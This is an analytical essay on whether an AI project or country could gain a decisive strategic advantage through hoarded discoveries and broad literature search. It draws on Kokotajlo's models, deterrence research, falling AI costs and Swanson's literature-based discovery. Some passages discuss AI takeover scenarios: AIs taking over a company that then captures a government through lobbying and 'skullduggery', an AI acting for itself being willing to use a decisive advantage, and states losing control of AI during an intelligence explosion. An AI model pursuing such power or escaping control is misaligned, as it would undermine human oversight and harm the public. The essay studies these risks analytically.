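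A common objection to step 4 is that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies with a toy model in which each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all the public ideas and its own private ones. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 900 ideas a year, while the leader hoards 60 and the runner-up hoards 50. The leader makes only about 6% of the discoveries, but its advantage over the runner-up grows by ten ideas a year.

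Kokotajlo doesn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research does, because people and institutions will stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried to hoard its early industrial technology, and smugglers and entrepreneurs carried it abroad, but Kokotajlo thinks a single company can keep secrets better than an entire economy. He also thinks investors will support the company while it keeps its best ideas off the market. If the other projects form a coalition to share their research, he counts the coalition as one more project that might win.

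In his sample scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries. A one-year lead shrinks to six months, but he says that six months is by then like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. This implies a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, whereas he started from 10 to 100 times. At that rate, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range meets his own 30-year standard.

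### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. In the example above, the leader gains ten ideas a year on the runner-up. But the runner-up acquires 950 ideas a year, 900 of them public, so it acquires ten in about four days. After five years of successful hoarding, the leader has added less than three weeks to its lead.

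Faster progress makes a lead harder to keep. Suppose the leader is three years ahead, and then everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast. The runner-up can now find three years' worth of ideas in about four months, so the lead shrinks to that. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard ten times as many ideas.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This represents the case where every project keeps its discoveries to itself and makes all its own progress. If public discoveries supply 90% of the leader's new ideas, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

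In the version of the model used in the review, a project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it can use. This implies a rule that Kokotajlo does not write out. If the leader discovers a share *s* of its new ideas itself, and progress becomes *M* times as fast, its lead in ideas is multiplied by *M* to the power *s*, and its lead in clock time by *M* to the power *s* − 1. The rule assumes that *s* stays constant, the rival is just as good at using ideas, and the lead is short compared with the time the speed-up takes. The table applies the rule to a leader that starts three years ahead.

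| Share of its new ideas the leader discovers itself | Growth of the lead in ideas at 10 times the pace | Clock-time lead at 10 times the pace | Clock-time lead at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 4.5 months | 0.6 months |
| 30% | 2 times | 7 months | 1.4 months |
| 90% | 7.9 times | 29 months | 23 months |
| 100% | 10 times | 36 months | 36 months |
| *Lead needed, by step 2* | | *36 months* | *3.6 months* |

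The last row matters because the lead needed is also shrinking. At 90%, the leader's clock-time lead shrinks more slowly than the lead it needs, and becomes large enough once progress is about 13 times as fast. At 30%, progress would have to be over 2,000 times as fast, which is far beyond anything Christiano had in mind, and at 10% it would have to be ten billion times as fast.

All this depends on step 2, which Kokotajlo still defends but supports mainly by analogy. A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He said he would like to see data showing that the lead needed, in years, has fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year, but he had none.

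He now thinks his original argument was wrong, and that leads tend to shrink automatically when many projects share in the progress. He still believes that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate. The rule alone does not support this. But if other projects hoarded discoveries too, the leader would produce more than 30% of the ideas it could use. If they published only half of their discoveries, the leader would produce 30 of every 65 ideas it could use, or 46%, and a speed-up of about 150 times would be enough.

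### Which discoveries rivals can repeat

For broad search, the model's distinction between public and private ideas applies to the sources as well as the discoveries. A system that searches published papers uses sources its rivals can also read. It can keep its discoveries secret, but a rival with a similar AI model can run the same search and may well find the same things, as when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same conjecture in computer science within days of each other. The lead then lasts only until a rival has the resources for a comparable search.

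But a rival can't search private conversations it never had. Suppose one company's AI talks regularly with 30% of all people and a rival's with 25%, and that each set of users is a random sample. In the earlier example, only one chemist has the problem and only one boat-builder knows the trick. The rival has a 25% chance of talking to each of them, and so about a 6% chance of talking to both. It could therefore repeat only about 6% of the leader's finds of this kind, even though it has nearly as many users.

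But if 20 people know about each half of the connection, the rival will almost certainly talk to at least one person from each group, and could then repeat over 99% of the leader's discoveries. The value of a private archive therefore depends on how many people know the typical useful fact. Facts that only one or two people know protect the leader most, but they may also be the hardest to check because nobody else can confirm them.

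Discoveries from conversations can also be hard to keep secret. To help the chemist, the system has to reveal the boat-builder's trick, and the chemist can then tell anyone. The company could secretly use the trick itself, but only if it makes coatings or can hire someone who does. A better way of training AI is easier to keep secret, because the company can use it on its own computers and sell only the results. Even then, somebody might steal it, since a file describing a thousand discoveries would fit on a memory stick.

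### What trailing rivals can do

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a decisive lead may be hard to reach even for the first country to build AGI, an AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of mental work. They imagine AI development as a series of numbered capability levels. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level an AI can dominate everyone one level below. Dominance may require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. A rival a few levels behind would then avoid being dominated even if it never caught up.

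Skeptics doubt that a decisive gap will open, partly because following may be easier than leading. Each further advance in AI may take more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can train its own model on the leader's answers. A follower can also steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level can stop a determined attack by a major state, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. A follower that stole only the model would still lack the leader's archive of conversations and list of discoveries.

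A state that expects to lose its independence may also attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think rivals would consider sabotage, and even missile strikes on data centres, if one country seemed close to a decisive advantage. Broad search might be harder to stop this way, because it can be spread over many ordinary data centres, while a large training run needs an enormous one. A search would also look much like normal use, so rivals might not know that anything important was happening, which would make them less likely to attack.

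An intelligence explosion could open a large gap quickly, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country would also be more likely to lose control of its AI during one, and so lose its advantage. This is a good argument against a government's hope of winning a race, but it doesn't rule out the AI itself gaining the advantage. They admit that none of their points is conclusive, since AI may also improve cybersecurity and defences against sabotage.

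Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage even harder to achieve. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that AI would have to bring a very sudden leap in military capability and remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If capabilities grew gradually, other states could build up their own or interfere before the advantage was complete. Most gains from broad search would be gradual in this sense. Thousands of modest improvements would make a country richer and its army better, but its enemies could still retaliate with nuclear missiles.

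A few discoveries could matter far more than the rest, such as those that help an attacker escape nuclear retaliation. Missile submarines are hard to destroy because they are hard to locate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI will make them easier to find. A new way to detect submarines could come from combining two obscure results, much as Penzias and Wilson could explain their noise once they learned of the right theory. But the attacker would have to destroy the land-based missiles as well as the submarines before anyone could respond. Pimpale lists other ways to escape retaliation, including missile defence, shelters for the population and killing the enemy's leaders before they can give the order. Each would require equipment and testing as well as a good idea.

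Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder could plausibly bring itself to use it. In the early Cold War, the United States had practical atomic weapons and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior American officers wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower refused because of the number of people it would kill. An AI acting for itself might have no such objection, and some dictators might not either.

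Experts disagree about how much AI could change this balance. In *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects "a billion superintelligent scientists", together with robot factories, to hopelessly outclass existing militaries within years. He thinks this advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Amadori and colleagues place this view in the dominance doctrine, described earlier along with the extinction doctrine. Their third category, the replacement doctrine, covers people who expect AI to take over much of human work without overturning the economic or military order. They see the main dangers as unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. Many experts hedge between the three doctrines.

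Broad search does not fit this scheme well, because it does not require superintelligence. It could be well under way even if the replacement doctrine were otherwise correct.

### Computing power and falling costs

If a decisive discovery exists, whoever makes the most attempts has the best chance of reaching it first. Generous and colleagues call this kind of search "scientific strip-mining". Where results are easy to check, they expect strategic advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on plentiful computing power and energy. A country with few mathematicians but many data centres could then compete in code-breaking. Whoever owns the most computers could also make far more attempts than anyone else.

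But followers benefit as attempts become cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as DNA sequencing became cheaper and six times as fast as computing power did. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

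Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that prices have fallen by an average of about 47% a quarter since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses a different method, estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3 times to 1,000 times, depending on the test and the level of performance.

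If the cost of searching falls at Epoch's rate, a search that costs the leader $1 billion today will cost a follower $77 million in a year and about $6 million in two. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget could repeat it after about 11 months, and one with a thousandth after 2.7 years. So although a thousandfold advantage in the number of attempts almost guarantees the better find in the earlier models, it gives a lead of less than three years on any particular search.

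The leader's money also buys more search each year, so the leader can keep running larger searches. It will always have the newest finds, while its rivals repeat the older ones. Whether this lead is decisive depends on how the value of finds is distributed. If the distribution has a heavy tail, a single find might be decisive, and the leader would have a year or two to use it, but if the tail is thin, the newest finds will be only slightly better than the ones everybody has.

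These prices are for answering test questions, so their fall overstates how quickly the whole process of discovery gets cheaper. The cost of a laboratory experiment is not falling 13-fold a year. If testing makes up most of the cost of a discovery, as in the earlier example, a rival with a small budget may take much longer to catch up. It also can't buy the leader's archive of conversations, however little computing power costs.

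The leading public models are close in performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from the Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,481 and 1,503. With a 22-point gap, people would prefer the highest-scoring model's answer to that of the lowest-scoring of these four about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, at 1,424, would win about 39% of comparisons with the leader.

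Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Anyone can download such a model, and no other company can switch it off. These figures make it hard to believe that a model alone would give its owner a long lead, though models whose answers people like about equally could still differ greatly in their ability to make discoveries, and public rankings leave out models that companies keep private.

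### How a lead could compound

A lead might last even if everyone had equally good AI. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy through the gaps between them. The main ones are the gap in the quality of their AI, Δ*x*, and the gap in how widely they use it, Δ*z*. Without the constant terms and the limits on hardware, the equations are:

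- rate of change of Δ*x* = *λₓ*Δ*x* + *β*Δ*z*
- rate of change of Δ*z* = *ρ*Δ*x* + *λ_z*Δ*z*

If *λₓ* and *λ_z* are negative, each gap would close on its own, because ideas spread and followers imitate. But wider use improves the AI (*β*), for instance by providing data to learn from, and better AI encourages wider use (*ρ*). The gaps grow without limit if *βρ* is greater than *λₓλ_z*. For example, if each gap would close on its own at 20% a year, the leader pulls away when *βρ* exceeds 0.04, which happens if *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2.

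In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower caught up, and in others, a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance, even without an intelligence explosion. A follower that acted early was much more likely to stop this than one that waited. A shorter article of the same name adds that a follower can match the leader's models and still lack its infrastructure and breadth of use.

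Broad search could have a loop of this kind, which would supply some of the feedback that discoveries like a better coating lack. If an AI introduces people to someone who can solve their problem, they will tell it more about their problems, and it can then make better matches and attract more people. The loop breaks if people talk to several AIs, or if most of the useful connections can be found in print.

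Sytsma's simulations do not estimate how likely such a loop is in reality. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. Even a side a hundred times as rich as its rival, the level Sytsma uses to mark an extreme case, might be unable to attack if the rival had nuclear weapons.

### States, companies and small groups

A leading country is likely to have a larger share of progress than a leading company. Christiano, who doubted that a company could gain a decisive lead, agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up. A government can also raise its share by law. If three companies in one country each made 15% of all progress, a government that pooled their work and classified it would have 45%. But the country would lose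 sales, and perhaps access to other countries' research.

Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company using lobbying and activism improved by technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", to take over the US government rather than fight it. He compares this to Cortés and Pizarro, who took over empires with a few hundred men and local allies. He usually assumes that AIs have already taken over the company. A company that captured a state would gain its laboratories, army and share of progress without having to make more discoveries than the rest of the world.

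This reply keeps the conclusion but changes the argument for it. The company now needs a lead in persuasion and political skill, and its scientific discoveries matter much less. Broad search might help with this too, because an archive of conversations would show which officials were unhappy, ambitious or in debt. But a company that tried this would face police, courts and rival politicians long before it faced a foreign army.

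### The leader's share and the time to catch up

One of the two quantities that would do most to settle the question is the share of the leader's new ideas that it discovers itself and keeps from others. In Kokotajlo's model, the leader takes over if this share is 90% but falls far short if it is 30%. Outsiders can't measure the share by counting publications, because hoarded discoveries aren't published. Inspectors with access to a company's records could compare the methods it uses with published ones, then check how many of its private methods its rivals had also found.

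Whether a lead becomes decisive also depends on how long rivals take to catch up. For AI models, Epoch's comparison suggests a year or less. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with spies. Falling costs suggest that a rival could afford the same search of published papers one to three years later, depending on its budget, and would still need time for the experiments. There is no estimate for discoveries that depend on private conversations. A laboratory could make one by searching its own archive for useful connections, listing them with dates, and recording when each first appeared elsewhere.

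## What papers and patents show about unmade connections

Published papers are dated, so anyone can check how long a connection was in print before somebody noticed it. The best-known cases come from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with a doctorate in physics. In the mid-1980s he began looking for medical discoveries by reading other people's articles.

### Fish oil and magnesium

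Swanson looked for what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". After ten years of work on it, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) described the pattern in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. One set of articles shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone who read both would suspect that A affects C. But if neither set cites the other, and no other article cites the two together, quite possibly nobody has read both. Researchers in literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of this idea, use published papers to infer such unstated links.

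In the first case, C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood flow to the fingers and toes. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes how Swanson worked through the titles by hand. The reasoning went like this:

1. About 2,000 articles dealt with Raynaud's. Some reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their platelets clumped together too easily.
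2. About 1,000 articles dealt with fish oil in the diet. Some reported that one of its fatty acids makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump.
3. The two groups of articles had almost nothing to do with each other.
4. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson published this suggestion in 1986.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial of 32 patients, who each took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, assigned at random. Using water baths as cold as 10°C, the researchers timed how long it took for an attack to stop the blood flow in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 minutes to 46.5. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which no other illness causes, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with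 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

This result is encouraging, but the trial was small. Its reported p-value for 5 in 11 versus 1 in 9 is 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to groups this small, gives about 0.16. If fish oil did nothing, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six. EBSCO's reference page *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still describes the evidence for fish oil and other supplements as preliminary.

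The doctors may have had the idea on their own. They said they ran the trial because these fatty acids help blood vessels cope with a shortage of blood, which they could have learned without Swanson. If they did have the idea independently, someone who found the connection in 1986 and kept it secret would have had a lead of less than three years.

In his second case, in 1988, Swanson connected magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect links. For example, magnesium can suppress spreading depression, a disturbance in the brain's outer layer that may play a part in migraine. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 groups of medical researchers had found low magnesium in migraine patients or had seen patients improve when they took magnesium. *The Role of Magnesium in Neurological Disorders*, a later review, also reports studies that found less magnesium in the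 blood serum, saliva and spinal fluid of people with migraine.

However, somebody had already made this connection. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 German article by H. Vosgerau, who gave magnesium injections to ten migraine patients and reported that their attacks quickly stopped. Only two articles cited it over the next 15 years. Two other papers linking magnesium to migraine had no citations before 1988. In the ten years after Swanson discussed them, about 57 articles cited one of the three, and all but two of those also cited Swanson.

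Swanson guessed that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because nobody could explain how magnesium would work, and that the eleven links supplied the explanation. If he was right, the search helped more by giving people a reason to act on the connection than by finding it. The case also shows how long a published result can go unused. A reader who noticed Vosgerau's article in 1973 and kept quiet could have stayed ahead for 15 years, but only in treating headaches.

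Swanson and Smalheiser list seven cases, and the other five are weaker. One led medical researchers to propose a clinical trial of arginine, an amino acid, to raise the level of a hormone-like substance in the blood. In two others, researchers had already linked the treatment to Alzheimer's disease, and the new part was a possible mechanism or a possible harm. None of the seven would give anyone power over other people. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* mentions that Swanson also found overlooked connections on a more worrying subject, viruses as weapons. A discovery there could contribute to a major strategic advantage.

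### How many more there might be

Swanson counted 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substances in a standard list of medical terms, which makes over 300 million disease-substance pairs. If one pair in a million were a useful treatment that nobody had noticed, as in the earlier example, there would be about 300 such treatments. That rate was only an illustration, and Swanson made little progress in trying to learn about the real one.

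He combined 18 substances with 47 diseases, nearly all chosen at random, and searched the medical literature from 1965 to 1987 for each of the 846 pairs. He found nothing for 789. Setting aside the pairs that researchers had studied or cited more than a little left nine neglected pairs, covered by 14 articles. Four of the nine involved magnesium or migraine, which he had deliberately added as a known case. Ill health stopped him before he could check whether the other five had any value.

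The method has produced few discoveries since. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four practitioners writing for the OECD, count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups and report that experiments have confirmed some of them. By October 2021, a research database listed 1,928 publications on literature-based discovery, far more than the number of connections the field has found. The small number of discoveries may be due as much to a lack of users as to a lack of connections to find. Smalheiser and colleagues note that tool builders rarely meet the biologists who might use their tools, and that biologists are not trained to search for hypotheses.

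They also describe a trade-off that would affect any broad search. If the steroid dexamethasone helps people with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too, but any specialist could think of that. Hypotheses further from what people already know are more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true. A smaller share of a system's hypotheses should therefore be true as it moves towards the distant connections that people are most likely to have missed.

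Swanson and Smalheiser's software, Arrowsmith, took the titles of articles on two topics, removed about 5,000 uninformative words, and listed the words that both sets of titles shared. A person with medical knowledge then had to do the hard part and decide which shared words pointed to a real connection.

Later programs tried to rank the candidates automatically. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports one program's results on Swanson's two famous cases. When it ranked candidates by the number of intermediate topics they shared with the disease, magnesium came 166th for migraine and fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's. A more refined statistical measure ranked them lower, at 458th and 1,512th. Someone testing the first Raynaud's list from the top would have gone through 1,024 other candidates before reaching fish oil. Some of those might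 have been good too, but a 32-patient trial for each would have needed over 32,000 patients. The program's list included fish oil, but the ranking gave no reason to test it before a thousand others, which is the verification problem again.

### How later systems earn their scores

Developers cannot run a clinical trial for every prediction, so they usually test a system on past research. They train it on papers published before a cutoff date, have it predict which unlinked topics will be linked, and count how many of the predicted links appear in later papers. Sourati and Evans tested their materials model this way, with a cutoff of 2001.

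A good score on such a test can mean less than it seems, because a link normally counts as a success if it appears in print, whether or not it turns out to be important. The easiest links to predict are also between topics that many people already study. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* acknowledges that its own method favoured established topics, because it used only concepts that had appeared at least nine times.

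The wrong answers in the test may also be too easy to reject. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) built a model that scored a combination of keywords from a real publication above a random combination about 98% of the time in biomedicine, 97% in physics and 95% for patents. But most random combinations make little sense, and the rare good ones are as hard to pick out here as they were for Gwern's critic. Suppose one in 10,000 possible combinations will appear in print next year. If a model picks out 95% of these and wrongly picks 5% of the rest, about one in 500 of its picks will be right.

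These tests also penalise the finds that would give a searcher the longest lead. If a system had suggested fish oil for Raynaud's in 1980, the suggestion would have counted as a mistake in a test that ended in 1985. A connection that nobody else will make for 30 years looks the same as a false one until somebody tests it. A high score therefore shows that a system can anticipate what scientists will do next, which would give its owner a short lead over them, but it is weak evidence of whether the system can find connections they would keep missing.

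### Do unusual combinations pay?

Another way to estimate the value of unmade connections is to look at unusual connections that people did make. Lee Fleming, then at Harvard Business School, did this for inventions in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001). He found that experimenting with new components and new combinations leads to inventions that are less useful on average. But Bazzichi and colleagues note in their summary of his work that the results also vary more, so both failures and breakthroughs are more likely.

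A searcher who can tolerate many failures may prefer new combinations. Suppose the usefulness of familiar combinations follows a bell curve, and that of new combinations follows another, with an average half a standard deviation lower but a spread 50% wider. New combinations would then be about seven times as likely to land at least three standard deviations above the familiar average. They have this advantage even with the thin tails of a bell curve, so Fleming's result does not show that the tails are heavy.

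In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues studied which journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers from every field of science. The 15,613 journals form about 122 million possible pairs. To find the unusual ones, they shuffled the citations between papers at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, and compared how often each pair appeared in the real and shuffled data. In 1980, for instance, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict, and with *Life Sciences* far less often.

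Uzzi and colleagues then gave each paper two scores. The first, taken from its median pair, measured how conventional the paper was overall. The second, taken from the pair at the 10th percentile, counting from the most unusual, measured whether the paper contained any unusual pairs. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table shows the share of papers from the 1990s that became hits.

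| | Contains unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most cited papers relied mostly on very familiar sources and added a few that people rarely combine. This pattern held across decades and in most fields, and citations peaked among papers that were more conventional than about 85 to 95% of the rest. This suggests that a broad search would work best by adding one distant idea to a well-understood problem, as in the coating example, rather than by joining two obscure ideas.

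Even so, only about 9% of the papers that follow the best recipe become hits, compared with the usual 5%. A searcher with 500 billion pairs to sort through needs a filter that improves the odds by a factor of thousands, and unusualness alone improves them far less.

Shi and Evans found larger effects with a different measure. They used almost 20 million biomedical articles, 541,448 physics articles and about 6.5 million US patents. Their model learned which topics were close together and which were popular, and used this to predict the next year's combinations. The less likely a paper's combination was under the model, the more surprising they considered it. They measured surprise separately for a paper's *contents* (its keywords) and its *contexts* (the journals it cited).

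In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, meaning among the 10% most cited of their year. Those with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely, and nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways became hits. The most surprising patents were only twice as likely as average to be hits. One reason may be that inventors already search more widely than scientists. Inventors cited distant fields at least as readily as nearby ones, while scientists strongly preferred sources close to the journal they were publishing in. If so, broad search has fewer neglected connections to find in technology than in science, although a strategic advantage would have to come from technology.

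The most promising pattern for broad search is that papers by scientists who went furthest outside their usual field to publish for a distant audience were 3.5 times as likely as average to be hits. These scientists often brought a solution from one field to a problem in another. A system that knew both fields could suggest the same solution without waiting for a scientist to move between them.

Citations are a poor measure of that kind of value, though. One of the 15 most cited papers of all time describes a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases. It ranked in the top 3% for surprising contexts but very low for surprising contents, and it is highly cited because so many people use the program. Nobel prize-winning papers, by contrast, have surprising contents but draw on less surprising contexts than average. Shi and Evans think prize committees undervalue work that crosses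 between fields, but citations may also overvalue it.

The closest evidence on economic value is a 2015 study of patents by Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise it, patents that started new topics tended to come from local search (deep work in one area), while economic value was associated with novelty and broader recombination. If so, broad search would be better at turning existing breakthroughs into valuable products than at producing new ones. It could create an economic lead, but a surprise weapon based on new principles might need deep work in one area.

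These studies also cannot show whether the tail is thin or heavy. If a hit is any paper in the top 5% or 10%, the share of papers that are hits is fixed, however valuable the best ones are. Shi and Evans found that surprise mattered even more for reaching the top 1%, which fits the idea that extreme successes come disproportionately from unusual combinations. One of their examples, a paper on fluorescent dyes that bind to calcium, has over 16,000 citations. But scientists often cite a paper because others have cited it, so a paper with a thousand times as many citations as another is not necessarily a thousand times as valuable.

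### The combinations nobody published

Every study in the last few pages covers only combinations that somebody chose to try, finished and published. The hit rate for broad search is the share of *all* examined combinations that turn out to be valuable, which can differ enormously from the share among published ones.

Suppose scientists try 1,000 familiar combinations and 1,000 distant ones. They publish 500 papers on the familiar ones, and a tenth of these become hits. The distant ones usually fail, so they publish only 50, but half of these become hits. In the published papers alone, distant combinations look five times as likely to produce a hit. But the distant attempts produced 25 hits and the familiar ones produced 50, so a distant attempt was half as likely to produce one.

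Scientists also have reasons for the combinations they try. A physicist who spends two years on a biology problem probably suspects that a particular method will work. A system that joins ideas at random has no such reason, so its distant combinations should do worse than the physicist's. A system with good judgement about which combinations to pursue might do better, but published papers cannot show how much better.

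If ten laboratories have tried a combination and given up without publishing the result, a system that reads only papers will keep proposing it. People complain about failed experiments in private far more readily than they publish them, so a company whose AI had access to those conversations could skip combinations that its rivals would still have to test.

Papers and patents can also understate the value of combinations, because companies keep some of their best methods secret and armies keep more of theirs secret. The most strategically important combinations may not appear in papers or patents at all.

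### The burden of knowledge

People might miss valuable connections because there is too much to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the study of 17.9 million papers, called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 article. (He is not the Charles Jones whose theorem appeared earlier.) As knowledge grows, scientists must learn more to reach the frontier of a subject, so they specialise more narrowly and have to work in teams to cover the same ground.

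Uzzi and colleagues report that the database they used was adding over 1.4 million articles a year across 251 fields. Those fields form over 31,000 pairs. Swanson and Smalheiser point out that specialties split when they grow too large for their members to follow, so as science grows, the number of specialties increases while their size stays roughly the same. Doubling the number of specialties produces about four times as many pairs.

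Teams make up for some of this. About 36% of papers by a single author contained unusual pairs of sources, compared with 40% for two authors and 50% for three or more. Papers by larger teams were no less conventional overall, and this combination of conventional sources with some unusual pairs produced the most hits. An AI that had read the papers in all 251 fields could, in principle, give a scientist working alone the same breadth as a team.

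But teams provide more than breadth. Larger teams' papers received more citations than smaller teams' papers even when both had the same mixture of familiar and unusual sources. Larger teams may do more experiments, catch more mistakes, or know more people who will cite them. An AI that did the reading would still leave much of the experiments and checking to be done.

AI researchers already cross disciplines more often when one idea inspires another than when they merge two ideas into a single method. In *CHIMERA*, Sternlicht and Hope (2025) used a language model to find 28,164 combinations of ideas described in the abstracts of AI papers. When one idea had inspired another, the two came from different disciplines 54% of the time. One team, for example, designed robots that explored unknown areas in the way that dogs herd sheep. Merged ideas came from different disciplines less than 10%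 of the time. If distant analogies are easy to notice but a working combination takes real knowledge of both fields, an AI with wide technical knowledge has more room to help with merging.

### More papers on fewer topics

So far, AI seems to have helped scientists publish more without leading them to study a wider range of topics. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied papers published between 1980 and 2025. Bazzichi and colleagues report that, in this study, natural scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%.

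The threefold difference is probably not all due to AI. Scientists who are already productive, or who have more money and assistants, may adopt new tools first. The number of papers is also a weak guide to the number of discoveries, particularly if AI makes papers easier to write. The narrowing is small, but it counts against the claim that AI will fill in neglected connections between fields.

One likely cause is that AI works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists who use it move towards heavily studied subjects. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. People with similar tools may also converge on the same ideas and duplicate each other's work.

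This is evidence about how scientists have used AI, and for most of those 45 years they used it to analyse data within one field. It is much weaker evidence about a system built to search between fields. If most researchers keep crowding into the topics that are easiest to study, such a system would also have less competition.

AI can also draw research toward subjects that lacked data. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Hill and Stein found that after its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. AlphaFold2 did this by supplying data where there had been none, which a search through existing papers cannot do.

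Evidence from drug development is less favourable to distant search. In the studies that Bazzichi and colleagues cite, AI sped up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and helped most in firms that knew the field well enough to reject false leads.

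## Tests and results of AI systems that look for new ideas

### A question from before the discoveries

In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had made no discoveries by connecting facts, even though they had taken in nearly everything people have written. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice when two facts about a symptom suggested a cure, as Swanson did with magnesium and migraine.

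In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern noted that tens of millions of people had used chatbots for serious work since late 2022, yet he knew of no major breakthrough that had resulted. He suspected this was because models don't think in the background and stop learning when their training ends. He knew of no person with comparable amnesia who had ever produced anything very new.

In 2026, after Dwarkesh asked his question, AI systems settled dozens of famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI obtained most of its October results by giving a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), so it did not need a daydreaming loop for them. Only some of the new results came from connecting facts that other people had left apart, which is the kind of discovery Dwarkesh had asked about.

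### Research ideas judged blind

Most of the early evidence came from experts comparing ideas on paper. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in language technology each wrote one research idea on one of seven set topics. An AI system wrote ideas on the same topics, and a model edited all the ideas into the same style so that the wording would not reveal whether a person or the AI system wrote them. The 79 researchers who scored the ideas gave the AI system's ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas, but rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible.

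The system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 (5%) were distinct. Avestimehr and colleagues' model predicts this kind of loss. Automatic judging also hardly worked. When sorting the best ideas from the worst, the best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the reviewers agreed with each other only 56% of the time, which suggests that nobody can tell much about a research idea by reading it.

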